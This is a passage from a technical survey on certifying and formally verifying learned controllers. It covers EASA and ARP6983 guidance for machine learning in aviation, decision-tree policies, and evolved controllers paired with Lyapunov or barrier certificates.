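These standards suit the check module, the safety net and the code that runs the network, but not the network's weights, since nobody can trace a weight of 0.37 to a requirement. Pagetti (2022) points out in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup* that existing certification standards do not address the learning phase. To close this gap, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing guidance and rules, and the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

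| Document | Subject | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance on machine learning that assists or cooperates with people | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Published in June 2026, comment period over |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed in November 2025 |
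| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Development and assurance of systems with machine learning | Draft, publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

None of EASA's documents in the table is binding, because the concept papers are guidance and an NPA (Notice of Proposed Amendment) is a proposal. NPA 2025-07 is also generic, but EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the specifications to individual areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

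The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE is late. The 2025 draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, set June 2026 as the target, but *WG-114*, the web page of EUROCAE's AI working group, still listed a draft in October. The 2025 draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. The ACAS Xu networks meet the condition on learning because they learned from the table. The limit to level C is a bigger obstacle, since Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong advisory could be catastrophic, and catastrophic failures belong to level A.

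The draft does not cover controllers trained by reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans a separate report on that gap for June 2027, but its list of planned documents has none specifically on evolved controllers.

### Where a proof counts as evidence

A verifier needs only the finished network, but EASA also considers how the network was developed. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. Applicants therefore have to show that their data are of good quality and representative of the system's operating conditions. EASA also expects robustness testing and in-service monitoring. A proof about the network can support the claim that it performs its function, but it does not remove the need for evidence about the data, testing and monitoring.

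The table makes several of these demands unusually easy to meet. In Issue 2, EASA asks for quantified limits on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on its training data. Statistical limits of this kind are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net reduces this gap to zero, because the developers have tested every input that can reach the network and corrected every error. They also argue that this test satisfies the objectives for verifying the model against its requirements. EASA has not endorsed this reading of its objectives.

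At the speeds that Christensen and colleagues measured on a desktop processor, running both systems on all their grid points would take about half an hour. A manufacturer could repeat the whole test on the aircraft's own hardware, which would account for that hardware's rounding. The box method can't be tested exhaustively in this way, because each box contains infinitely many states. It depends on the verifiers being sound, and Reluplex is not guaranteed to be sound when it uses floating-point arithmetic. If a verifier wrongly passes a box, the check module sends the states in that box to the network, and nothing corrects the network's output.

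*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which uses ACAS Xu as an example, accepts formal verification as evidence but requires developers to show that the formal model is valid. For the hybrid system, that includes showing that the assumption of fixed speeds is valid. Damour and colleagues supplement the proof with simulations that compare the hybrid system with the table in complete encounters. These simulations are one of the 120 elements in their argument for certification. They included the simulations because an authority may ask for additional assurance, since nobody can trace how a network reaches its output.

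Most learned components have no table to check them against. Pagetti calls ACAS Xu the simplest situation, a substitute model with a known right answer for every input. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) applies part of the draft ARP6983 process to a system that finds objects in images. No formula specifies which images contain an object, so the developers first had to define the conditions in which the system will operate and then design a dataset that covers them. A verifier could still prove that small changes to an image never change the answer, but developers need data and testing to judge whether the answer is right.

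## Decision-tree policies

The hybrid ACAS Xu system needed a verifier to work out which advisories a network can give in each box of states. A decision tree provides this information directly because it divides its input space into boxes and takes one action in each. This makes input-output properties easy to verify, even if an algorithm produced the tree. Closed-loop properties remain hard to verify because a set of starting states splits into more and more pieces as it passes repeatedly through the tree.

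### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

Each node of an ordinary decision tree compares one input with a fixed threshold. The comparisons along the path to a leaf limit the range of each input, so the states that reach the leaf form a box. To verify an input-output property, a verifier checks that each leaf's action is acceptable wherever its box overlaps the property's input region. The work grows linearly with the number of leaves, without the case splitting that a ReLU network can require.

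As an invented example, the following tree controls a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at up to 20 m/s, takes ten readings a second and can slow down by 5 m/s²:

| Leaf | Speed v | Distance d | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 10 m/s | Below 11 m | Brake |
| 2 | Up to 10 m/s | 11 m or more | Hold speed |
| 3 | Above 10 m/s | Below 42 m | Brake |
| 4 | Above 10 m/s | 42 m or more | Hold speed |

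As derived earlier, such a car must brake whenever d < v²/10 + v/10. Leaves 1 and 3 satisfy this condition because they always brake. Leaves 2 and 4 never brake, so they must not contain any state that requires braking. The right-hand side grows with v, so checking the highest speed in each leaf is enough. In leaf 2 this is 10 m/s, which requires braking below 11 m, and in leaf 4 it is 20 m/s, which requires braking below 42 m. Neither leaf contains such a state, so the property holds, and a car that starts with enough room to stop will never hit the obstacle.

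If the 42 m threshold were 35 m, the check of leaf 4 would return a counterexample such as v = 20, d = 38. An engineer could correct that threshold without affecting leaves 1 and 2. The tree brakes earlier than it has to. At 11 m/s, for example, it brakes from 42 m, although 13.2 m would be enough. A tree with more leaves would follow the curve more closely.

Local robustness is just as easy to check. At v = 8 and d = 14, the car holds its speed. It would brake only if the distance reading fell by more than 3 (leaf 1) or the speed reading rose by more than 2 (leaf 3), so errors of up to 2 in both readings cannot change the action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) reports this calculation for a tree with 385 leaves that plays Pong. The calculation took less than 3 seconds for each of five states. For a network trained on the same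 game, Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Today's network verifiers are much faster than Reluplex, so the gap is probably smaller now.

A tree also avoids most rounding problems. Comparing a reading with a stored threshold involves no arithmetic, so the deployed tree makes the same decisions as the tree in the proof. These advantages apply to single trees. An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees whose boxes overlap, and *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) uses a dedicated solver for ensembles.

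### Imitating a trained network

Trees are harder to train than networks. Changing a threshold near the root can send many states to different leaves at once, which makes reinforcement learning unstable. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) lists several ways to address this, including imitating a neural network, approximating a table produced by formal synthesis, and using specially adapted reinforcement learning.

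VIPER, an algorithm by Bastani and colleagues, trains a decision tree to imitate a network. The network first controls the machine in simulation, and VIPER trains a tree on the recorded states and actions. The tree then controls the machine. Its mistakes lead to states that the network would have avoided, so VIPER records what the network would have done in them, adds these examples to the data and trains a new tree. For Pong, it ran 80 such rounds of ten games each.

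A small tree can't copy every decision, so VIPER concentrates on the important ones. It weights each state by

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total reward to expect if the network stays in control, Q(s, a) is the reward to expect if the machine takes action a first, and the minimum is over all actions. For a car, this difference is small when the obstacle is far away, because any action leaves time for correction. Just before the last chance to brake, it is large. With this weighting, a tree with 769 nodes achieved a perfect score in Pong. Without it, a perfect score required 7,967 nodes. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues needed 9,757 nodes to get close to the network's reward (4,014 compared with 4,189), so trees do not stay small on every task.

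The network's guarantees, if it has any, do not carry over to the imitation, which can also introduce new faults. Bastani and colleagues showed this with a version of Pong that has a wall in place of the opponent. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test games. To prove that it never loses, they only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies to every later block of 40 steps. The tree and the motion of the ball are both piecewise linear, so they could write all 40 steps as one formula and give it to the SMT solver Z3.

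The solver found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The original network did not fail in this case. Bastani and colleagues found a region where the tree took a clearly bad action, and added one node at the top of the tree to override it. The solver then proved in under 5 seconds that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also removed the counterexample.

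### Training the tree directly

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, which trains a decision tree directly instead of having it imitate a neural network. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a controller by calculating how a small change to each parameter would affect the reward. This doesn't work directly for a tree, because a tiny change to a threshold usually leaves every decision unchanged. SYMPOL uses the real tree to select actions, but treats each comparison as a smooth transition from "no" to "yes" when calculating the adjustments. The controller remains an ordinary tree throughout training, so it doesn't need a final conversion, which could lose information.

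Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with trees of up to eight levels, trained to imitate a network with a simplified version of VIPER. The table shows average rewards on three control tasks, where higher is better.

| Task | SYMPOL | Imitated tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −150 | 241 |

The SYMPOL trees were also smaller. They could have up to 255 nodes but averaged only 50.5 after redundant branches were pruned, compared with 291.6 for the imitated trees. The network still performs much better on LunarLander. Marton and colleagues concede that trees may not be ideal for physical relationships, which often involve several variables at once. The braking tree has the same problem because it must approximate a curve in v and d with rectangular steps.

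A tree of this size is small enough to read, and reading it can reveal faults in the training. In one task, an agent has to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding lava. SYMPOL solved it consistently, but the tree showed that the agent had learned only to follow a wall and avoid the lava. During training, the goal had always been in the same corner. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They then trained a new tree with random positions, and this tree solved the changed task.

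### Compressing a controller that is already proved correct

VIPER and SYMPOL produce a tree before anything is proved about it. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier et al., 2020) starts with a controller that already has a proof. Synthesis tools such as SCOTS and Uppaal Stratego divide a plant's states into cells, calculate which actions keep the plant within its specification, and list one or more permitted actions for each cell in a table. These tables are correct by construction but often too large for the small processors that control machines.

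The program dtControl turns such a table into a tree. It splits the states into two groups so that the permitted actions within each are as uniform as possible, then keeps splitting the groups until all the states in a leaf have exactly the same permitted actions. The tree has to match the table exactly because a single wrong entry could invalidate the proof. In most machine learning, fitting the data this closely would be a mistake because the tree has to generalise to new cases.

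If the table permits several actions in a state, dtControl can also keep just one of them. It gives priority to actions that many states share, which makes the tree much smaller. The following table compares the two approaches for trees whose nodes each test a single input.

| Controller | Entries in the table | Leaves, keeping all permitted actions | Leaves, keeping one action |
|---|---|---|---|
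| Pole on a cart | 271 | 127 | 6 |
| Heating for ten rooms | 26,244 | 8,649 | 4 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 494 | 2 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 169,195 | 21,598 |
| Road traffic | 16,639,662 | 6,287 | 98 |
| Aircraft | 2,135,056 | 456,929 | Not applicable |

The heating controller must keep ten rooms within a temperature range, using heaters in only two of them. Its four-leaf tree turns on the first heater if the second room is at or below 20.625 °C, and the second heater if the fifth room is at or below the same temperature. Ashok and colleagues point out that the other eight rooms therefore don't need temperature sensors. The aircraft controller compresses less well. Its table permits only one action in each state, so dtControl can't choose among actions to make the tree smaller, and the tree has more than a fifth as many leaves as the table has entries.

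A tree that keeps all the permitted actions has the same guarantees as the table. A tree that keeps only some of them preserves every safety guarantee, because the machine still never takes a forbidden action. But it can break a guarantee that the machine will reach a goal, as Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021) explain in *dtControl 2.0*. Suppose a robot at a junction is permitted to wait or drive on, and both actions are safe. If the tree always chooses to wait, the robot will never reach its destination. The synthesis tool can prevent this by permitting only actions that make progress.

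The guarantee also covers only the states in the table. A tree returns an action for any input, including states for which the synthesis tool found no safe action. The machine must still convert its continuous measurements into the table's cells as the original proof assumes.

A safe tree may still be useless. The table for the cruise control takes up 418 MB, and its smallest tree has 3 nodes. This tree slows the car to its minimum speed, so the car never hits the one in front but doesn't follow it closely either. A tree that keeps all the permitted actions needs 987 nodes if each node tests one input. Ashok and colleagues reduced this to 11 by letting the nodes test formulas derived from the equations of motion. Similarly, the test d < v²/10 + v/10 could replace all three thresholds in the braking tree. With such tests, the regions covered by the leaves are no longer boxes, which makes new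 properties harder to check, but the tree still inherits the table's guarantees.

### Following a tree through the closed loop

The braking tree could be proved safe for unlimited time because a certificate function had reduced the problem to an input-output property. Without such a function, a verifier has to follow the tree and plant together over time. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina et al., 2023) proves that safety over unlimited time is then undecidable even for the simplest plants, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every tree and plant. For a fixed number of steps, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete. It is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with input size, and all known algorithms for it can take exponential time.

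One approach is to write all the steps as a single formula, as Bastani and colleagues did for the simplified Pong. They also used it for CartPole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole hinged on top. A tree with 3 nodes earned the maximum reward. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up, but only for ten steps and with a linear approximation of the equations of motion.

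The alternative is to calculate the reachable set. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) do this in *VESPA*, a system that verifies and improves trees. In its basic version, the verifier represents the reachable states as boxes and repeats the following steps:

1. Cut each box along the splits of the tree, so that all the states in a piece get the same action.
2. Move each piece forward by one time step, and enclose the result in a new box.
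3. Discard every box that is identical to another one or lies entirely inside it, provided that the same action led to both.
4. Stop if a box contains an unsafe state, and otherwise start again with the remaining boxes.

For example, suppose the car with the braking tree starts with a speed between 9 and 11 m/s and a distance between 41 and 44 m. The tree cuts this box into three pieces: cars at up to 10 m/s hold their speed, faster cars within 42 m brake, and the rest hold their speed. After a tenth of a second, the braking cars have speeds between 9.5 and 10.5 m/s, so the split at 10 m/s cuts their box in two. Some of the fast cars that held their speed are now closer than 42 m, so their box also splits, and the verifier now has five pieces.

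In a larger tree, a box can cross many splits at once. Even if each box split into only two at each step, there would be more than a billion boxes after 30 steps. Discarding any box that lies inside another slows this growth without weakening the proof, because the analysis of the larger box already covers every trajectory from the smaller one.

The new boxes are also slightly too large because they include states that no car in the group can reach. After one step of braking from 41 m, a car that started at 10 m/s is at about 40.0 m with a speed of 9.5 m/s, and one that started at 11 m/s is at about 39.9 m with a speed of 10.5 m/s. The box around these states also includes a speed of 9.5 m/s at 39.9 m, which is unreachable. If the extra states fall on the other side of a split in the tree, the verifier applies a different action to them, and the error grows.

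Zonotopes can avoid this error because they capture how speed and distance depend on each other. If the equations of motion are linear, a zonotope moves forward exactly. But cutting a zonotope along a split usually leaves a shape that isn't a zonotope, so the verifier has to enclose it in a larger one. Boxes don't capture the dependence, but cutting them is exact. König and colleagues therefore use boxes for CartPole, where the tree changes its action often. They use zonotopes for MountainCarContinuous, where position and speed are closely linked because a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley.

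Like Bak and Tran's search, VESPA checks the state only at the end of each time step. Schilling and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by following the reachable set in continuous time. In their model, the tree reads the state once per control period and holds its action until the next reading, while differential equations describe the motion in between.

In Schilling and colleagues' CartPole example, little of the difficulty of verification comes from the tree. The tree, shown in their slides, has only three leaves. It pushes the cart one way if the pole's angle is at most −0.014 or its rate of rotation is at most −0.201, and the other way otherwise. The plant is more complex, with four variables and equations that contain sines, cosines and products of variables. With a control period of 0.02 seconds, the ten steps that Bastani and colleagues verified for CartPole would correspond to 0.2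 seconds.

### Fine-tuning on counterexamples

When verification fails, VESPA, like ReachECO, goes back from the unsafe states to earlier ones from which the machine could still recover (ten steps back for CartPole). It then continues to train the tree, starting half of the practice runs in these earlier states and half in ordinary starting states. If the verifier finds the new tree at least as good as the old one, the new tree replaces it and the process repeats.

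König and colleagues compared this with a baseline that started all practice runs in ordinary states. The baseline also used the verifier to reject trees that had become worse. For both tasks, the aim was a proof for 200 steps. The trees came from SYMPOL. Each method had 48 training runs for CartPole and 60 for MountainCarContinuous.

| | Before | VESPA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, mean number of verified steps | 63.8 | At least 92.7 | At least 85.2 |
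| CartPole, mean reward (maximum 500) | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCarContinuous, runs that ended with a proof | 0 | 53 | 46 |
| MountainCarContinuous, mean reward | 84 | 92 | 92 |

Verifying a controller for MountainCarContinuous means proving that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position in the standard task. According to König and colleagues, earlier proofs covered only 15–30% of these positions. Because the car always starts at rest, the starting states differ only in position, so the verifier could divide them into 16,384 thin slices and follow each separately. Before fine-tuning, it proved that the car reaches the goal from an average of 55.7% of the slices.

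The baseline also produced 46 proofs, so much of the improvement would have happened without the counterexamples. They more clearly sped up learning. On CartPole, VESPA reached a mean of at least 85.1 verified steps after two rounds of training, while the baseline took ten.

No CartPole tree was verified for all 200 steps. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 VESPA runs and 26 of the baseline runs, so the real number of safe steps may be higher than the table shows. The starting value of 63.8 is not typical of all SYMPOL trees, because König and colleagues included only trees for which the verifier had reported a violation before running out of memory. This excluded the trees from 13 other training runs.

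Some of the reported violations were false alarms. König and colleagues re-examined 21 violations reported on CartPole by dividing each set of starting states into 16 smaller boxes and running the verifier again. In 16 of the 21 cases, the verifier found no violation in any of the smaller boxes at the step where it had first reported one. False alarms were rare for MountainCarContinuous. In a separate test, the verifier failed to prove that the car reaches the goal from 2,737 groups of starting states, and simulation found a real failure in 98.6% of them. König and colleagues argue that any false alarms on CartPole did not harm training, because the trees improved faster with the counterexamples than without them.

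### Reward as evidence of safety

In CartPole, the controller earns one point for every step until the pole leans too far or the cart leaves its track, so the reward measures exactly what the safety property requires. To find out whether high-scoring controllers are safe, König and colleagues trained 21 trees with VIPER and 32 controllers with SYMPOL, then selected three of each that had averaged at least 490 out of 500 points over 30 runs. The verifier confirmed that all six are safe for the first ten steps, but it could not verify any of them for 200 steps, and for one it stopped at 27.

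This doesn't prove that all six are unsafe, because the verifier can raise false alarms or run out of memory. But two of the VIPER trees did leave the safe region before step 200 in some runs when König and colleagues simulated them from 100 million random starting states. One of the two failed from only 12 of these states, so testing it from 1,000 random states would have about a 0.01% chance of revealing a failure, and testing it from a million would have an 11% chance. Of all 21 VIPER trees, 20 failed in at least one simulated run.

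Average reward is thus poor evidence that a controller never fails, even when the reward penalises every failure. Like any result from random simulation, it can only show that failures are rare for the mix of starting states tested. However, a tree that fails about once in eight million runs may be safe enough for many purposes.

On CartPole, VESPA increased the number of verified steps, but the mean reward fell from 496 to 423. König and colleagues suspect the reward fell because training runs ended after 200 steps, while the reward counts up to 500. Training gave the trees no reason to keep the pole in a position from which they could balance it beyond 200 steps, and a proof for 200 steps would not have required this either.

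A controller can earn a high reward and still lack properties that the reward doesn't measure. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that a CartPole tree is stable, meaning that the cart and pole eventually come to rest with the pole upright. Their tree had a perfect reward, but neither it nor the network it imitated was stable, since the reward only required the pole not to fall. They then trained a tree to imitate a classical controller designed for stability. This tree has 3 nodes and calculates its force with a linear formula in each leaf. It also earned a perfect reward, and they proved it stable when all four variables start within 0.03 of the target by finding a certificate function. The proof uses a polynomial approximation of the equations of motion, so it doesn't strictly apply to the exact equations.

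## Formulas evolved or trained together with a proof

Bastani and colleagues built their stable CartPole tree first and looked for a certificate function afterwards. This order can fail, because a controller that works well may have no certificate simple enough to find. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and Rutgers University therefore made the proof part of the search, so a controller is finished only once a verifier has proved it correct. Their controllers are formulas or short programs, often only a line or two long.

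### Lyapunov and barrier conditions

Suppose the controller and plant together obey ẋ = f(x), where x is the state and ẋ is its rate of change. Along a trajectory, a function V of the state then changes at the rate

V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x)

where the gradient ∇V lists the slopes of V in each direction. This rate depends only on the current state, not on the rest of the trajectory.

A Lyapunov function proves that the plant settles at a target state, here x = 0. It has to satisfy

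V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and V̇(x) < 0 for every other x near the target

V then works like a store of energy that drains until the plant comes to rest at the target.

A barrier function B proves that the plant never enters an unsafe set. It has to satisfy

B(x) ≤ 0 in all starting states, B(x) > 0 in all unsafe states, and Ḃ(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0

A trajectory could become unsafe only if B rose through zero along it, which the last condition rules out. The braking proof used d − v²/10 in a similar way, with the sign reversed.

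Verdier and Mazo (2020), in *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming*, combine the two ideas. Their controllers have to bring the plant from a starting set I to a goal set O without leaving a safe set S. If the plant has no sudden jumps, this is guaranteed when some function V and some positive number γ satisfy three conditions:

1. V(x) ≤ 0 everywhere in I.
2. V(x) > 0 everywhere on the boundary of S.
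3. V̇(x) ≤ −γ in every state of S that lies outside O and has V(x) ≤ 0.

V starts at or below zero and falls by at least γ per second, so the trajectory cannot reach the boundary of S, where V is positive. V has a minimum on S, so it cannot keep falling forever, and the trajectory must eventually enter O.

A plant with a single state variable is enough to try this by hand. Let ẋ = x + u, so that the state runs away from zero if the controller does nothing. The controller u = −3x changes this to ẋ = −2x. Let S be the range from −2 to 2, I the range from −1 to 1, and O the range from −0.1 to 0.1, and try V = x² − 1:

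- Between −1 and 1, V is at most 0.
- At −2 and 2, V is 3.
- V̇ = 2x · (−2x) = −4x², which is at most −0.04 outside the goal.

All three conditions hold with γ = 0.04. V has to fall by at most 0.99 before the plant reaches the goal, so the proof guarantees arrival within 25 seconds. The plant actually arrives within 1.15 seconds.

Now suppose the motor limits u to between −1 and 1. At x = 1, the controller outputs −3 but the motor applies only −1, so ẋ = 0 and x stays at 1. The third condition fails there, so x = 1 is a counterexample. If the starting set is narrowed to between −0.8 and 0.8, V = x² − 0.64 proves the controller correct again.

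### Evolving the controller and certificate as a pair

Genetic programming evolves formulas or programs by mutation, recombination and selection. It usually stores them as expression trees, with operations at the nodes and variables and constants at the leaves. Verdier and Mazo (2017) state in *Formal controller synthesis via genetic programming* that, to their knowledge, nobody had combined genetic programming with formal verification to design controllers. Earlier researchers had scored evolved controllers only on samples or simulations.

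Verdier and Mazo restrict the formulas with a grammar, a set of rules for building them. A simple grammar for polynomials has two rules:

- A polynomial is a constant times a monomial, or the sum of two polynomials.
- A monomial is a variable, or a variable times a monomial.

The program starts from "polynomial" and applies grammar rules at random until only variables, constants and operations remain. An engineer can build expert knowledge into the grammar, for example by allowing only linear controllers or adding sines. Each member of the population pairs a controller with a candidate for V.

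The search in the 2020 version of the method has six steps:

1. Generate a small random population, typically between 8 and 28 pairs.
2. Tune the constants in each pair with CMA-ES, an algorithm that tries random variations and moves towards those that score better.
3. Score each pair on 100 sampled states, plus any counterexamples from earlier rounds.
4. If a pair satisfies every condition at all of these states, let the SMT solver dReal check the conditions over the whole region. If dReal reports a violation, add it to the samples.
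5. Copy the best pairs into the next generation. Fill the remaining places by mutation, which replaces a random branch of a tree with a new one, and crossover, which swaps branches of the same type between two pairs.
6. Repeat from step 2 until dReal proves all the conditions for one pair or the search reaches its limit on generations.

For each condition, the score on the samples is 1/(1 + e), where e measures the total size of the violations. The score for a condition counts only if the pair satisfies all earlier conditions at every sample, so the search first finds a V of the right shape and then makes it decrease. A pair gains one more point for each condition the solver proves. When two pairs have the same score, the one with fewer constants ranks higher.

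In the one-dimensional example, suppose the samples in I are 0, 0.5 and 0.9, and a candidate has V = x² − 0.9. V is negative at all three, so the pair satisfies the first condition at the samples. But dReal checks all of I and might return x = 0.98, where V is about 0.06. Adding this state to the samples lowers the score for the first condition to 0.94, and changing the constant can now raise it.

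Trying thousands of candidates does not weaken the final proof, because a sound verifier accepts only pairs that satisfy the conditions everywhere. With tests alone, a candidate can pass by luck, and the chance of this grows with the number of candidates tried. However, if the verifier has a bug that lets a wrong pair through, a search that continues until the verifier accepts something is likely to trigger it.

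### An evolved controller for a pendulum

Verdier and Mazo (2018), in *Formal Synthesis of Analytic Controllers for Sampled-Data Systems via Genetic Programming*, evolved a controller that balances a pendulum on a cart. The state consists of the pendulum's angle from the upright position, x₁, and its rate of rotation, x₂. With their constants filled in, the equations of motion are

ẋ₁ = x₂

ẋ₂ = 19.6 sin x₁ − 16x₂ + 4u cos x₁

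Both variables start between −0.5 and 0.5. The controller has to bring the angle within 0.25 radians (14°) of upright and the rate of rotation within 1 radian per second of zero. It reads the state every thousandth of a second and holds its output in between, and the output cannot exceed 6 in either direction. One run produced this controller and certificate:

u = −11.0824x₁ − 13.2558x₂

V = −22.2281 + 52.1542x₁² + 13.0965x₁x₂ + 17.3873x₂²

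The first two conditions are easy to check by hand. In the starting set, V is at most about −1.57, which it reaches when x₁ and x₂ are both 0.5 or both −0.5. On the boundary of the safe set, which allows angles up to 2π and rates up to 10, V is above 1,600.

The third condition is harder because of the sine, the cosine and the limit on u. If the pendulum leans by 0.5 radians and is momentarily at rest, the controller outputs −5.54, the rate of rotation changes by −10.1 per second, and V̇ is about −66. That is far below the −0.1 that Verdier and Mazo required in their case studies, but the solver has to check every state outside the goal at which V is at most zero, including angles of up to about 38°. It also has to cover the pendulum's motion between two readings, which Verdier and Mazo enclose with a straight-line prediction plus a bound on its error.

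With two further conditions on V, they also proved that the pendulum eventually remains in the goal set permanently. Each of the ten search runs took between 4 and 14 generations, with an average time of four and a half minutes.

The valuable part of the result is the certificate, because the controller is ordinary linear feedback that an engineer could have designed by hand. The grammar allowed up to three linear or constant formulas with a rule for switching between them, but one formula was enough, so evolution contributed little to the controller's form.

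### What the solver's tolerance means

No algorithm can decide every statement about inequalities that contain functions such as sines. The SMT solver dReal avoids this problem by allowing a small tolerance δ, which Verdier and Mazo set to 0.001 in 2018. As with other SMT solvers, the user enters the negation of the condition to be proved. The verdict "unsat" proves the condition without any tolerance, while "δ-sat" means a state violates the condition or comes within about δ of violating it.

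The tolerance can therefore cause false alarms but not false proofs. In the one-dimensional example, V = x² − 1 equals 0 at x = 1, so the condition V ≤ 0 holds there with no margin, and dReal may report a violation. With V = x² − 1.01, the margin is 0.01 and dReal must return "unsat".

Verdier and Mazo make such false alarms less likely by requiring a margin of at least δ when they score candidates on the samples, so the search favours pairs that dReal can accept. The margin may also absorb some rounding in the deployed controller, but they do not prove this.

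### Success rates and run times

The following table lists experiments in which at least one of the two formulas evolved. The first four are from 2018 and the last two from 2020.

| System | State variables | What evolved | Runs that ended with a proof | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | Certificate | 10 of 10 | 16 s |
| Second-order polynomial system | 2 | Certificate | 10 of 10 | 48 s |
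| Third-order polynomial system | 3 | Certificate | 9 of 10 | 205 s |
| Pendulum on a cart | 2 | Both | 10 of 10 | 268 s |
| Boost converter | 2 | Certificate | 3 of 10 | About 41 min |
| Nonholonomic integrator | 3 | Controller | 7 of 10 | 20 min |

The times in the last two rows cover only the successful runs. Where only the certificate evolved, the controller chooses from a short list of fixed outputs, such as −1, 0 and 1, picking the one that makes V fall fastest.

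The boost converter, a circuit that raises a voltage by switching between two modes, is difficult because the starting and goal sets lie close to the edge of the safe set, so a simple quadratic V is unlikely to work. Verdier and Mazo added terms such as 1/(1.66 − x₁), which rise steeply near the edge, and let the rest of V evolve. Because they supplied these terms themselves, their search was only partly automatic, though they point out that users of an earlier method also had to add such terms by hand until they found a solution.

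The nonholonomic integrator is a simplified model of a wheeled vehicle, which can't move sideways. A theorem by Brockett implies that no continuous formula of the state can make it settle at a single point. The task was only to reach a box around that point, and the grammar offered linear, polynomial and discontinuous controllers. Six of the seven successful runs produced discontinuous controllers, and the other produced a polynomial. The search thus showed that a continuous formula is enough to reach the box.

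For easier systems, this freedom is often unnecessary. Verdier and Mazo also ran the method with the controller fixed as linear and V as quadratic, so that only the constants could change. With continuous readings of the state, all ten runs succeeded on each of five systems, in average times from 4 to 34 seconds. The method also worked when the acceleration of the pendulum on the cart could deviate by up to 0.5 from the model at any moment, though the average time rose from 12 to 24 seconds.

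### Reachable sets instead of certificates

A single function V cannot express tasks with deadlines or several stages, such as visiting three places within 25 seconds. *Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems* (Verdier, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2020) evolved controllers for these tasks and verified them by computing reachable sets.

The program first evolves a controller that works in a handful of simulations. It then evolves disturbances that make the controller perform as badly as possible in those simulations, and improves the controller until it can handle them. A tool called CORA then computes the reachable set, which covers the states the system can reach from any starting state under any permitted disturbance. If this set violates the task's requirements, the program finds the starting state responsible, adds it to the simulations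 and evolves the controller further.

| Task | State variables | Duration | Median time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car turning left | 4 | 1 s | 42 min | 204 min |
| The same car with limited inputs | 4 | 1 s | 61 min | 117 min |
| Robot visiting three regions | 4 | 25 s | 24 min | 62 min |
| Aircraft landing | 3 | 18–20 s | 165 min | 423 min |

All ten runs succeeded on every task. The times leave out the preparation of a reference trajectory, which the controller then follows.

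As with other forward methods, a correct controller can fail the check. Verdier and colleagues address this during the search by rewarding controllers that stay further from a violation and by favouring short formulas, which may lead to tighter bounds. An engineer who verifies a finished controller cannot make the proof easier in this way.

The evolved landing controller fits in a 916-byte text file. An earlier method for the same manoeuvre produced a table-like controller of 2.87 MB, or 0.15 MB with a single action per state. However, that method took less than 12 minutes and allowed for measurement errors, which the evolved controller does not. Evolution is therefore worth the longer computing time mainly when the machine has very little memory. Verdier and colleagues rounded the constants printed in their paper to three digits, so the proofs do not strictly apply to the printed formulas.

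In his doctoral thesis, *Formal synthesis of analytic controllers*, Verdier (2020) recommends certificates for plants with few state variables and large starting sets, and reachable sets for plants with more variables and small starting sets. The car in the example starts within 20 cm of its nominal position in each direction, at a speed between 19.9 and 20.2 m/s. A certificate for the pendulum on the cart covers starting angles from −29° to 29° and has no time limit.

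### Training a program against the verifier

VEL, from *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* by Wang and Zhu (2023), trains a program instead of evolving a formula. Reinforcement learning first produces a short program from a grammar of if-then-else branches and linear formulas. One of these programs controls the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system with two state variables:

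if 28.33x₁ + 4.23x₂ + 4.16 ≥ 0, then u = 6.79x₁ − 8.56x₂ + 0.35

else u = 11.01x₁ − 13.50x₂ + 8.71

The second formula steers the system past an obstacle, then the first takes it to the target. The program succeeded in extensive simulations, but the verifier could not prove that the system always reaches the target, because the computed reachable set kept growing.

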